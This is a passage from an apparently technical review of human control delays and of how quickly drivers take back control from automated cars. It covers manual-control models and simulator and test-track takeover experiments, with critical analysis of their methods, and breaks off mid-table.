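The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is greater than the angle in radians, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution only if λτ is less than 1. If λτ is 1 or more, every gain is either too weak or too strong.

The range of workable gains narrows well before that point. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and λ = 2, the error doubles every 0.35 seconds and any gain from 2 to about 4 works. With λ = 3, it doubles every 0.23 seconds and the gain must be between 3 and 3.5. Once λ reaches 1/0.3 = 3.33, where the error doubles every 0.21 seconds, no gain works. A real person's gain varies from moment to moment, so they would probably lose control at a somewhat lower λ.

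In 1966 Henry Jex and colleagues turned this limit into a test, the critical tracking task. A person tries to keep an unstable pointer near the centre of a display while λ gradually rises, until they lose control. Trained people typically last until λ is around 5 or 6 per second, when an uncorrected error doubles about every eighth of a second. Proportional control can work up to that point only if the person's delay is less than about 0.2 seconds.

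Most tracking tasks leave room for personal style, which makes it hard to tell whether someone is slow or just cautious. A task with a highly unstable pointer leaves almost no room for style, so the result depends mainly on the person's delay. According to McRuer and Krendel, laboratories were using such tasks to measure the effects of alcohol, amphetamine, fatigue, heat, noise and enforced bed rest.

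Balancing a stick on a fingertip is an everyday example of control with a delay. Shorter sticks fall faster. For a uniform stick of length L, the tilt grows at a rate λ = √(3g/(2L)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. λ is 3.5 per second for a 1.2-metre broomstick and 9 per second for an 18-centimetre pencil.

Moving the hand affects how the tilt accelerates, so the person has to respond both to the tilt and to how fast it is changing. Repeating the calculation for this case gives a limit of λτ < √2, or

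L > (3/4) g τ².

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the shortest stick a person could balance this way is about 29 centimetres long. This fits the common experience that people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

### What prediction can and cannot recover

The limits described so far apply to a person who responds directly to what they see, but people can also anticipate. A driver who has just turned the wheel knows that the car is about to change direction and can ease off without waiting to see it happen.

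Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, describe a model that includes this ability, which they developed with William Levison. The optimal control model assumes that a trained and motivated person does as well as possible given their human limitations. It has four stages:

1. The person sees the error and how fast it is changing, but late and with some random inaccuracy.
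2. An estimator combines these observations with knowledge of how the machine behaves, to work out what the machine was doing τ seconds ago.
3. A predictor brings this estimate up to date, using the person's knowledge of their own recent control movements.
4. A controller chooses a movement, which the hand carries out with a further lag of about 0.1 seconds and some random variation.

The controller's gains are the ones that keep the average squared error small without requiring very rapid hand movements.

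Kleinman and Baron compared the optimal control model with tracking experiments. When the stick set the speed, they used a delay of 0.15 seconds, and the model's predictions for the size of the error, its rate of change and the stick movements were all within about 10% of the averages for four people. When the stick set the acceleration, they used a delay of 0.21 seconds and again got a close match. The effective time delay depends on the model used. The 0.21-second delay is shorter than the 0.33 seconds in McRuer and Krendel's data for the same kind of machine, partly because the optimal control model treats the lag in the hand separately.

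The close match is also less impressive than it looks, because the model has several adjustable parameters. For example, Kleinman and Baron chose a hand lag of 0.08 seconds for one task because it fitted slightly better than 0.1 seconds. MIT OpenCourseWare warns about the model for this reason.

The model is still useful for separating the effects of delay that a person can overcome from those they can't. Take the runaway system again, and suppose random disturbances keep pushing it. If P is the variance (the average squared size) of the person's misjudgement of where the system was τ seconds ago, and the disturbances add variance at a rate W, then the variance of their misjudgement of where it is now is

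P e^(2λτ) + W (e^(2λτ) − 1)/(2λ).

The first part is the person's earlier misjudgement, which has grown during the delay. The second comes from disturbances too recent for the person to have seen their effects. The person's own control movements do not appear in the formula because an ideal predictor knows about them and allows for them fully.

In theory, good prediction can therefore get a person past the λτ < 1 limit, but any misjudgement grows during the delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it grows by a factor of 1.8 if λ is 2, and by 4.5 if λ is 5. A driver can allow for a turn of the wheel they made 0.2 seconds ago, but not for a gust of wind or another car's swerve that started within that time.

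Researchers disagree about whether the brain contains a predictor like this. Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022), in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*, describe a proposal that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, forms two internal models. One quickly predicts what a movement will feel and look like. The other delays a copy of that prediction so that the brain can compare it with the real feedback when it arrives. In support, they cite experiments in which people could estimate the position of their unseen hand, even while an outside force disturbed it. They also note that some researchers explain such anticipation without internal models.

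### Control in bursts

In both the crossover model and the optimal control model, people adjust their movements continuously. In intermittent control, the rival account, they look, plan a short movement, carry it out and only then plan the next. This account would fit the finding that a person who has just begun choosing one response has to delay the next.

The tracking data show some sign of this. McRuer and Krendel found that when people controlled acceleration, they moved the stick in pulses, and the stick spent more time on either side of the centre than in the middle. In 2011 Ian Loram and colleagues had people control an unstable load on a screen either by holding a joystick continuously or by tapping it gently. Tapping worked slightly better, and when people tried to control the load as well as they could, their most common rate was about two taps a second.

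It is hard to tell from tracking data whether a person steers continuously with a delay or makes a series of short planned movements, because the two can look the same once researchers average over many movements. The difference matters more for a single sudden event, since a continuous controller always responds after the same delay, while an intermittent one may first have to finish the current movement. At two movements a second, that could lengthen the delay by up to half a second.

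### When the system changes without warning

Everyone in these experiments was practised and already in control of the machine, with their hands on the controls, and had been watching the error for some time. Someone taking over from automation has to get to that point first. The closest evidence from this field comes from experiments in which the machine suddenly starts to respond differently while a person is controlling it. The person has to detect the change, identify how the machine now behaves, and adjust their control to suit.

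van Ham (2021), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, a master's thesis, reviews earlier experiments that found people adapted fully within 2 to 5 seconds. In van Ham's own experiment, six aerospace engineering students sat in a simulator and used a side-stick to keep an aircraft's pitch on target. At first the stick roughly set how fast the pitch changed. Between 33 and 44.5 seconds into each run, it switched to roughly setting the acceleration instead. Someone who carried on responding only to the size of the error, with the same gain, would now cause growing swings. The students had to press a button when they noticed the change.

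Over 96 runs, the median time from the change to the button press was 6.6 seconds, but some presses took more than 40 seconds. Three presses came before anything had changed, and in one run the student never noticed the change.

The students could not have kept control for 40 seconds without adapting, so van Ham used their stick movements to find when each student started responding more to how fast the error was changing, as the new behaviour required. In runs where the student pressed the button within 7.4 seconds, this response reached its new level an average of 7.2 seconds after the change. In the slower runs it took 7.9 seconds, although the button presses came much later. People therefore often adapted before they knew, or were sure enough to report, that anything had changed.

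van Ham describes this adaptation as almost immediate, which seems too strong for a process that took over 7 seconds to complete. The timing is also imprecise, because each estimate used three seconds of data. Pressing a button on the same stick may have delayed some reports too.

To find out what made people notice the change, van Ham looked at the period 0.3 to 0.6 seconds before each press, allowing for reaction time. In about two thirds of cases, the error or its rate of change had peaked at between 2 and 4 times its pre-switch standard deviation (a measure of its typical size). A simple rule that signals a change when either one exceeds 3.9 standard deviations gave fairly realistic results. It detected the change between 2.2 and 7.4 seconds after it happened in 47% of runs and later in 32%. It gave a false alarm in 9% and detected nothing in nearly 12%. A rule from a 1969 model, with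 a much higher threshold, would have missed the change in 93% of runs.

If people do use something like this rule, part of the delay is unavoidable because the error has to grow large enough to stand out from ordinary wobble. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms. Van Ham suggests that people who control more forcefully notice a change in the machine sooner because it produces large errors sooner.

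These times are probably shorter than they would be for a real surprise. van Ham had told the students to watch for possible changes, and they had practised on runs that contained one. Every run in the experiment contained the same change, so they may have come to expect it, although van Ham did not check this. However, several said the change was hard to spot, and van Ham thinks more training would have made their detection times less variable.

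Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, argue that fixed models such as the crossover model miss how pilots adapt to unexpected faults. In their model, the pilot knows how the aircraft normally behaves and gradually corrects this knowledge when the aircraft behaves differently. They prove that there is a maximum pilot delay below which the errors stay within bounds, but the proof does not show how long real pilots take to adapt.

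An effective time delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how long a person needs to take back control. Even people who had their hands on the stick and were watching for a change needed several seconds to detect it and adapt. A driver returning to the wheel has less information. They have no recent sense of how much the car normally wobbles, so they may not recognise an unusual error. They also didn't make the latest steering movements, so they can't use them to predict what the car will do next. If the automation has been steering slightly into a crosswind, for example, the driver may only notice the wind when they straighten the wheel and the car drifts.

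## Takeover experiments in simulators and on test tracks

Researchers study how drivers take back control by putting them in a car that drives itself, giving them something else to do, and then handing control back to them. Most use driving simulators, because it would be unethical to send volunteers towards a broken-down lorry on a real motorway. A few use test tracks or public roads.

A typical session starts with a short practice drive. The automation then drives on a simulated motorway while the participant reads, plays a game or watches a video. Some minutes later an obstacle blocks the lane ahead, and the car issues a takeover request. The researchers set the time budget by choosing how far away the obstacle is at that moment. Cameras and sensors record when the person looks up, touches the wheel, brakes and steers, and the simulator logs the car's path. Each takeover therefore produces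 several response times, along with measures of how well the person drove.

### Five seconds or seven

An experiment at BMW became a model for much of the later work. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back*, had 32 BMW employees travel at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a simulated three-lane motorway, seated in a full-size car body on a moving platform. Participants worked on a visual search task, with a running score to keep them absorbed. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it issued a takeover request.

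After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash in the lane ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. Half the participants were 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7 seconds away. No other traffic blocked the middle lane. Another 13 employees drove the same road by hand and came upon the same crash without any alert.

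The table gives the averages. Peak acceleration combines braking and sideways acceleration, and tyres on a dry road lose grip at around 10 m/s².

| | 5 seconds from the crash | 7 seconds from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
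| Peak acceleration, driving by hand throughout | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers, so its average for the 7-second group, the 2.89 seconds in the lorry example, can be lower than both figures in the table.

Drivers with 2 more seconds of warning braked about a second later, which left them roughly one extra second for the manoeuvre. Both groups heard the same tone, so those with less time probably hurried because the crash ahead looked closer, at 167 metres rather than 233.

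Drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked more often and checked their mirrors less than those given more time. Three of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. Few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so most could not have known whether a car was in their blind spot.

There is weaker evidence that the shorter budget made the manoeuvres more violent. Gold and colleagues excluded four people who had been paying extra attention to the road, which left groups of only 15 and 13, and the difference in peak acceleration between the groups was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was significant at both distances.

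That second gap is also more revealing, because the two groups had similar amounts of time left when they acted. Drivers in the 7-second automated group had about 4.1 seconds. Those who drove by hand and met the crash at 5 seconds had about 3.8, leaving out one person who moved before the crash was visible. The manual drivers still drove far more smoothly, presumably because they already knew what was around them. Only a handful of people were in the manual group, but the result suggests that the same amount of time helps drivers less when they have just looked up.

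### Traffic in the next lane

Gold's participants could safely skip checking the middle lane because it was empty. Körber and colleagues varied the traffic in a 2016 experiment, whose takeover times Liang and colleagues tabulate. The set-up was almost the same as in the lorry example, with a stopped vehicle ahead and the same speed and time budget. Half of the 72 participants were young adults (average age 23) and half were older people (average age 67). Each took over three times, once with empty neighbouring lanes, once with 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and once with 20.

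Takeover times averaged about 2.6 seconds with no traffic, 3.4 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre and 3.5 seconds with 20. The older drivers were about as fast as the younger ones. More than a tenth of the takeovers in traffic ended in a crash with the stopped vehicle or a car in the next lane. Crashes were significantly rarer without traffic.

Traffic did not affect how quickly people put their hands on the wheel, which they could do without knowing anything about the road. Similarly, in Zeeb's experiment, reading slowed drivers' recovery but did not delay them in grasping the wheel. In a 2014 paper, Gold and Bengler reported that people with a 7-second time budget first looked at the road after 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.8 seconds. The extra delay in traffic must come after that, while the driver works out where the other cars are and what to do.

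Takeover time alone therefore does not show how good a takeover was, so time and quality have to be measured separately. In the BMW experiment, drivers with less warning acted sooner but chose worse manoeuvres. In the traffic experiment, slower takeovers went with more crashes, but the delay itself may have been sensible, because checking the road before swerving takes time.

Some drivers respond promptly but still fail to avoid a collision. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some people pressed the brake, which technically counted as taking over, but did nothing else to prevent the collision. Takeover times alone would not distinguish them from the other drivers.

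### Tablets, phone calls and sleep

The driver's activity before a takeover seems to affect the average takeover time less than one might expect. Half of Gold's participants did a task on a handheld tablet and half did the same task on a screen in the centre console, and none of the measures differed significantly between them. With groups that small, the experiment could easily have missed a delay of a few tenths of a second while people put the tablet down.

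In the traffic experiment, half the participants played Twenty Questions with the experimenter to simulate a hands-free phone call. The game had no significant effect on their takeover times. However, one player, aged 79, did not respond to a takeover request that sounded while the experimenter was answering a question, and the experimenter had to step in. Averages of completed takeovers leave out cases like this, which safety engineers most need to know about.

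Liang and colleagues also list results from a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues that compared ways of alerting the driver. With a sound alone, takeover times averaged 2.32 seconds for people in a phone conversation and 2.23 for people watching a video. With sound, light and vibration together, the averages were 2.22 and 1.95. The standard deviations were all around 1 second, so takeover times varied much more from driver to driver than the averages did between alerts or activities.

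*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, taking over after sleep. Twenty-four people who had slept only about four hours the night before came to a simulator in the evening. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a reclined driver's seat while the car drove. Then the seat came upright, an alarm sounded and a voice told them to take over. They had 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel, or the car would stop by itself. The road was straight and empty at this point, and those who took over then drove through a town for 5 to 10 minutes.

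The researchers used brain recordings to measure how deeply each person was sleeping when the alarm went off. Drivers woken from light sleep took noticeably longer to press the button than those who were already awake. Drivers woken from deeper sleep also tended to take longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Driving errors showed the opposite pattern, rising after deeper sleep. Judging the danger by takeover time alone would therefore make light sleep seem worse than deeper sleep.

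The delay after light sleep may partly be chance, since 24 people taking three naps each gave at most 72 awakenings, split among the sleep stages. The errors are easier to explain, because after deeper sleep people's brains still showed the slow waves typical of sleep, while their hearts beat faster than usual. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the faster heartbeat reflected the stress of having to drive while still half asleep. They recommend that designers avoid waking drivers from deeper sleep or, failing that, give them time to recover before they drive. Aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty, far longer than any takeover request could allow.

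### How long the steering takes to settle

A driver may still steer badly after getting past the obstacle. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues studied this in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where 46 experienced drivers travelled along a motorway at about 70 mph. Their results cover the 37 with usable data. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, and the driver steered by hand for a minute before it came back on. In the other, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. The drivers faced no obstacle or other emergency at either kind of switch-off.

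The researchers divided the first minute of manual driving into 5-second blocks and measured how much the car wandered within its lane in each block and how much of the steering consisted of quick corrections. Both were low for the first 10 seconds, rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds, and levelled off after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre.

The steadiest period came first, which Merat and colleagues interpret as a lag before the drivers properly resumed control. The automation had left the car in the middle of its lane and pointing along the road, so it could probably continue for a while with little steering. The drivers began making corrections once it had drifted far enough to need them. If this is right, the sharp rise reflects drivers relearning how the car responds, much as the students in van Ham's experiment had to when their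 aircraft began to respond differently.

This 10-second lag is compatible with takeover times of 2 or 3 seconds, because Gold's drivers had to respond to a crash ahead, whereas the Leeds drivers had no reason to act at once. An evasive manoeuvre within a 7-second budget would be over before the Leeds drivers had begun to correct their steering in earnest. The long settling period matters more for what comes next, such as a bend or a second hazard a few hundred metres on.

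The 35 to 40 seconds is how long the steering took to stop changing. The experiment had no fully manual drive for comparison, so the steering could have settled before or after it returned to how the same person normally drives. The figure is therefore also not quite a stabilisation time as defined earlier.

Drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily when the automation switched off on a schedule than when it switched off because they had looked away. In the second case, their gaze continued to wander for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the switch-off. That may be true, but the experiment cannot separate expectation from distraction, because the unexpected switch-offs happened when drivers were looking away. The steering results are also open to interpretation. Drivers made more quick corrections after the scheduled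 switch-offs, which the researchers count as a sign of better control, but the difference in how far the car wandered was not significant.

### When nobody is in a hurry

Most handoffs in a working Level 3 car would be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton studied these in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). Their 26 participants drove a simulator twice, once reading a newspaper while the automation was on and once monitoring the system. They took significantly longer to resume control after reading, and in both cases they took much longer than people in earlier, more urgent experiments. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the difference in medians at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

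In the simulator half of *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), the median time from the takeover request to switching the automation off was 4.56 seconds. The middle half of the responses fell within a 1.63-second range, but the fastest took 1.97 seconds and the slowest 25.75. At 70 mph, a car would cover about 140 metres in the median time and 800 metres in the longest. The researchers argue that designers should plan for the slower responses, up to the 95th percentile, as makers of car seats plan for very tall and very short people.

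The long times are harder to interpret. The researchers had told participants to take over only when they felt it was safe, and no obstacle was approaching. Someone who took 25 seconds may have finished a thought or waited for a gap in traffic. Participants chose when to act, and many could surely have acted sooner if they had needed to. Drivers in the BMW experiment also used part of any extra time they had, though the delays were smaller.

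Whether drivers needed the 25 seconds or were just taking their time hardly matters for a planned exit, because the car can issue the request early. It matters a great deal in an emergency. If designers assumed that drivers need 25 seconds, they would conclude that no practical warning time is long enough. But if they dismissed the delay as dawdling, they could overlook a driver who really needed that long to get ready. These experiments do not show how many of the slow drivers needed the time.

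### How much buffer drivers want

Since takeover times vary so much, a fixed time budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose instead a budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (November 2025), they tried to find out how large the buffer should be.

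In a simulator in Delft, 57 people travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while doing a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. Each person took back control nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory load. Each request to take over came 7 seconds before the car would have reached a collision in its lane. The participants then had to pass the collision and return to the right-hand lane. Afterwards they used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

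Nobody crashed, but people generally wanted more than 7 seconds to take over. Denser traffic made them brake harder and feel less safe, as in the earlier traffic experiment. A heavier memory load also made the takeovers feel riskier, but it did not significantly affect how hard people braked or steered.

The preferred budget grew with the time the driver had taken:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

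A driver who took over in 2 seconds would want about 7.9 seconds in total, leaving a buffer of 5.9 seconds. One who took 5 seconds would want 10.4, leaving 5.4. The multiplier of 0.86 is close to 1, the value it would have if everyone wanted the same buffer. It would be 0 if everyone wanted the same total time, however slow they were. The median preference was 6.35 seconds for people who took over quickly and 5.30 for slower ones.

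These numbers describe what people said after safe takeovers. The researchers make a stronger claim from the driving data, that performance improved as the buffer grew and levelled off at 5 to 6 seconds. But they did not assign the buffers. Every driver had a budget of 7 seconds, so a driver with a 6-second buffer had taken over in 1 second. The finding may only mean that quick drivers in easy traffic drove well. No one could have had a buffer much longer than 6 seconds either, so the experiment cannot show that a longer one would not help.

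Li and colleagues, whom the Delft paper cites, avoided this problem in an earlier experiment by setting the interval themselves. They timed their requests so that drivers had 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds left after taking over. All the takeovers succeeded, and drivers liked 4 seconds best, which is well below the Delft figure. These drivers had experienced the different intervals instead of imagining them.

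The Delft researchers turn their medians into a rule in which the car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver predicted to need 2.9 seconds therefore gets 9.25 in total, while a slightly slower driver predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.40. The researchers suggest that people who take over very quickly have rushed and want time to recover. That might justify a larger buffer for them, but hardly a sudden jump at 3 seconds. The equation above would give a smoother rule.

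The rule's time budgets were on average 13% closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the budgets participants said they preferred. The gain is modest, since most participants wanted more than 7 seconds and a longer fixed budget would also have achieved part of it. No participant experienced an adaptive budget. The approach also works only for system limits that the car can predict, and the researchers exclude sudden events such as another car cutting in.

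### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching the road already, so noticing and looking up should take no time. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether watching the road is enough for drivers to respond in time. On a test track near Gothenburg, Volvo employees sat in a car that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. It did this almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the lead car swerved, revealing either a car-shaped balloon or a filled rubbish bag about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead. For 76 of the drivers, the automation neither braked nor gave a warning.

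The researchers had told all of these drivers to supervise the car and to steer or brake whenever necessary. Sixty also had classroom training on what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a message to watch the road. Some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Neither holding the wheel nor the type of object made a difference to the crash rate. The object had already been visible for a few seconds as the drivers came over a crest about 200 metres away, before the car ahead hid it again.

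Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos to note when each driver looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed were later at every step, and some reached the object without ever putting their hands on the wheel. But the other 55 drivers avoided the same object, so 3 seconds was enough for most people in that situation.

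The interviews help to explain the difference. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to deal with the object, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late. A driver who has just looked up from a book spends the first seconds gathering information, but these drivers had already seen the obstacle, knew roughly what it was, and were waiting for the car to brake.

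More warning time gives a slow driver a chance to finish responding, but a driver who is waiting for the car to act may just keep waiting. Even so, another second or two might have saved some of the drivers who realised too late that they had to act. A message that makes clear who needs to act should help both kinds of driver. In later test-track work by the same group, fewer drivers crashed when an automated system issued a takeover request before the same event.

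The researchers attribute the crashes mainly to trust. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object crashed, and high-trust drivers generally responded later. But drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just driven into a balloon car has an obvious reason to say they trusted the automation, so the ratings may partly be a result of the crash. Evidence from before the crash is more convincing. Tivesten and colleagues examined where the drivers had looked during the preceding half hour and found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Others had stared at it fixedly or had been slow to respond to the reminders. These drivers seem to have been supervising less actively well before the object appeared.

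Based only on the seconds available, all 76 drivers could have steered or braked, but 21 did neither in time. This had little to do with how fast people can react.

### Can a simulator stand in for the road?

Participants in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt, so they may respond more slowly than they would with their own safety at stake, or take risks they would avoid in traffic. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues repeated their simulator experiment with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. The drivers heard the same recorded request to resume control. A safety driver sat beside them, but the participants remained responsible for the car throughout.

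The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds for Tesla drivers on the road, compared with 4.56 seconds in the simulator, and the slowest response was 15.41 seconds, compared with 25.75. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the real danger on the road, and point to older studies in which people also used in-car controls faster there than in a simulator. But people in the simulator had to find and press a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a lever by the wheel. The Tesla drivers were also a different group of people, and had taken extra training for insurance purposes. Any of these differences could account for part of the 1.5-second gap between the medians.

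The researchers accept that simulator times are not accurate in absolute terms, but argue that simulators have relative validity, which means that an effect found in the simulator has the same direction and a similar relative size on the road. They support this with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of takeover times. To calculate it, they paired each Tesla driver with a simulator driver of similar age and sex, pooled the times from each setting, and sorted both lists from shortest to longest. A high correlation was almost guaranteed, because two sorted lists always rise together. The result shows that the two sets of times are distributed similarly, with most responses bunched together and a few very long ones, but it cannot show that a person who is slow in the simulator would be slow on the road.

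A proper test of relative validity would vary a factor, such as the amount of traffic, both in the simulator and on the road, and check whether it had the same effect. The closest this study comes is its comparison between taking control and giving it up. In the simulator, taking control was slower, with a median of 4.56 seconds against 4.20 for giving it up. On the road, taking control was very slightly faster, at 3.08 seconds against 3.18. These differences are too small to be strong evidence against simulators, but they do not support the claim of relative validity either.

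The frequent requests in these experiments also probably make people look faster than they would be in everyday use. Participants in the Southampton study were asked to take or give up control every 30 to 45 seconds. In Delft, participants had nine requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. These intervals are too short for anyone to become absorbed in something like a film. Eriksson and colleagues argue that frequent requests help participants get past the novelty of the system and show how much each person's times vary. That is reasonable for studying variation, but it leaves out the surprise of a first request after months of uneventful driving.

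The sessions are short. Gold's participants had been riding for about 14 minutes, and the half hour on the Volvo track is long for such experiments. Most volunteers are awake, sober and aware that someone is observing them. BMW's participants were 28 years old on average. Both BMW and Volvo recruited their own staff, who may know more about cars than most customers, although Volvo excluded test drivers and people who worked on automation.

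Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond when its prototypes failed on public roads, according to Eriksson and colleagues. Those drivers were professionals whose job was to watch for failures, so their times, though measured in real cars, are an even worse guide than simulator results to how quickly a commuter reading a newspaper would respond.

Lack of danger may make people slower in a simulator, while expecting the request makes them faster, so no simple correction can turn a simulator time into a road time. Comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy because both sides share the same artificial conditions. The finding that traffic delays the manoeuvre but not the return of the hands to the wheel is likely to hold on a real motorway, even if the true delay is not exactly 0.9 seconds.

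The time budgets may be the least realistic part of these experiments. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars in situations where their steering automation reached its limits. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Gold and Bengler's drivers took longer than either interval to look up.

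## Results pooled across many takeover studies

A takeover experiment usually tests a few dozen people in one or two road situations, and results often conflict on what makes people slow. Pooling many experiments helps to show which effects are consistent across them. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used real cars.

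Zhang and colleagues measured takeover time from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They excluded studies where the obstacle came into view some seconds before the alert, because drivers could have been responding to either. They included theses and conference posters as well as journal papers to reduce publication bias.

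The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the alert started a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread between conditions, not between individual drivers.

### Three ways to compare the studies

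Zhang and colleagues analysed the averages in three ways, each with a different weakness.

The within-study analysis compares pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differ in one respect, such as whether drivers held a tablet. It then averages the differences across the experiments that made the same comparison. This is the best evidence of cause and effect, but each comparison included only 4 to 17 studies.

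The between-study analysis correlates takeover times with 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' age and the type of alert. It can use all the data, but experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too.

The mixed-effects model estimates the effects of several features at once. It also gives each study its own constant, to absorb whatever made times in that laboratory generally long or short:

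ln(takeover time) = constant + effects of the features + study's own constant + leftover error

Because the model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, each feature multiplies that time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Holding a device has a coefficient of 0.231, and e^0.231 is 1.26, so it makes takeovers 26% longer. That adds 0.56 seconds to a 2.15-second takeover and 0.89 seconds to a 3.43-second one.

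The table shows the results in seconds. The middle column is the simple difference between the averages of conditions with and without each feature. The last column starts from a typical urgent Level 3 takeover, for which the model's estimate is 2.15 seconds. In this case, the driver is doing a visual task without holding anything, the alert is a sound, and other traffic doesn't affect the takeover.

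| Change | Within studies | Between studies | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Doing a visual task | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Having to consider other traffic | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.43 |
| Getting an alert instead of none | −0.58 | +0.35 | not in final model |
| Alert includes a sound | −1.41 | +0.47 | −0.51 |
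| Alert includes vibration | −1.41 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | not coded | not coded |

The within-study figures for sound and vibration are relative to a purely visual alert. Those two figures and the one for traffic each come from five or fewer studies, too few to reach statistical significance with the test Zhang and colleagues used.

In the alert rows, drivers who got an alert were slower on average than drivers who got none, although alerts made people faster when a single experiment tested both. Simple comparisons between studies can mislead because the experiments without an alert mostly tested Level 2 drivers, who should have been watching the road. In the mixed-effects model, which accounts for the level of automation, a sound shortens the takeover.

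Holding a device lengthened takeovers in all three analyses, probably because the driver has to put it down and move their arms. Cognitive load and purely auditory tasks had no clear effect. This fits the earlier finding that a phone-like conversation did not significantly delay drivers, though takeover time does not measure how well they drove afterwards.

People took over one second faster the second time, a large effect for something that most experiments treat as a nuisance. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, the pooled average of 2.72 seconds includes many practised responses. Someone whose car hands back control for the first time in months would probably take longer. People who could anticipate the request, for example from the weather or a regular schedule, took over about half a second faster.

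Age had no consistent effect on takeover time in six experiments that compared age groups, some with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70. Across studies, average age correlated weakly with takeover time (r = 0.22), but studies with older participants also tended to use different simulators, and age had no significant effect in the mixed-effects model. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tasks, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for this by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other activities. Few studies have tested people over 80, so the result may not apply to them.

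Together, these features still leave much of the variation unexplained, and about 78% of what the mixed-effects model could not account for was between studies. Even when experiments have the same reported features, their results typically differ from the model's prediction by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Speed, the loudness of the alert and drowsiness may all contribute, but too few papers reported them to include them in the analysis.

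### People take longer when they have longer

The strongest pattern in the pooled data is that drivers take control more slowly when they have more time. Takeover time averaged 3.95 seconds in low-urgency conditions and 2.25 seconds in high-urgency ones. Zhang and colleagues explain this using Heikki Summala's distinction, originally made for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with 15 seconds to spare may check the mirrors and straighten the seat before taking the wheel.

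How much longer people take is less certain. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, cite earlier reviews that found takeover time rises by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second of time budget. Liang and colleagues list six experiments that tested more than one budget and reported exact average times. Most show a smaller increase. The last column compares the shortest budget with the longest.

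| Experiment | Time budgets (s) | Average takeover times (s) | Increase per extra second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 0.40 |
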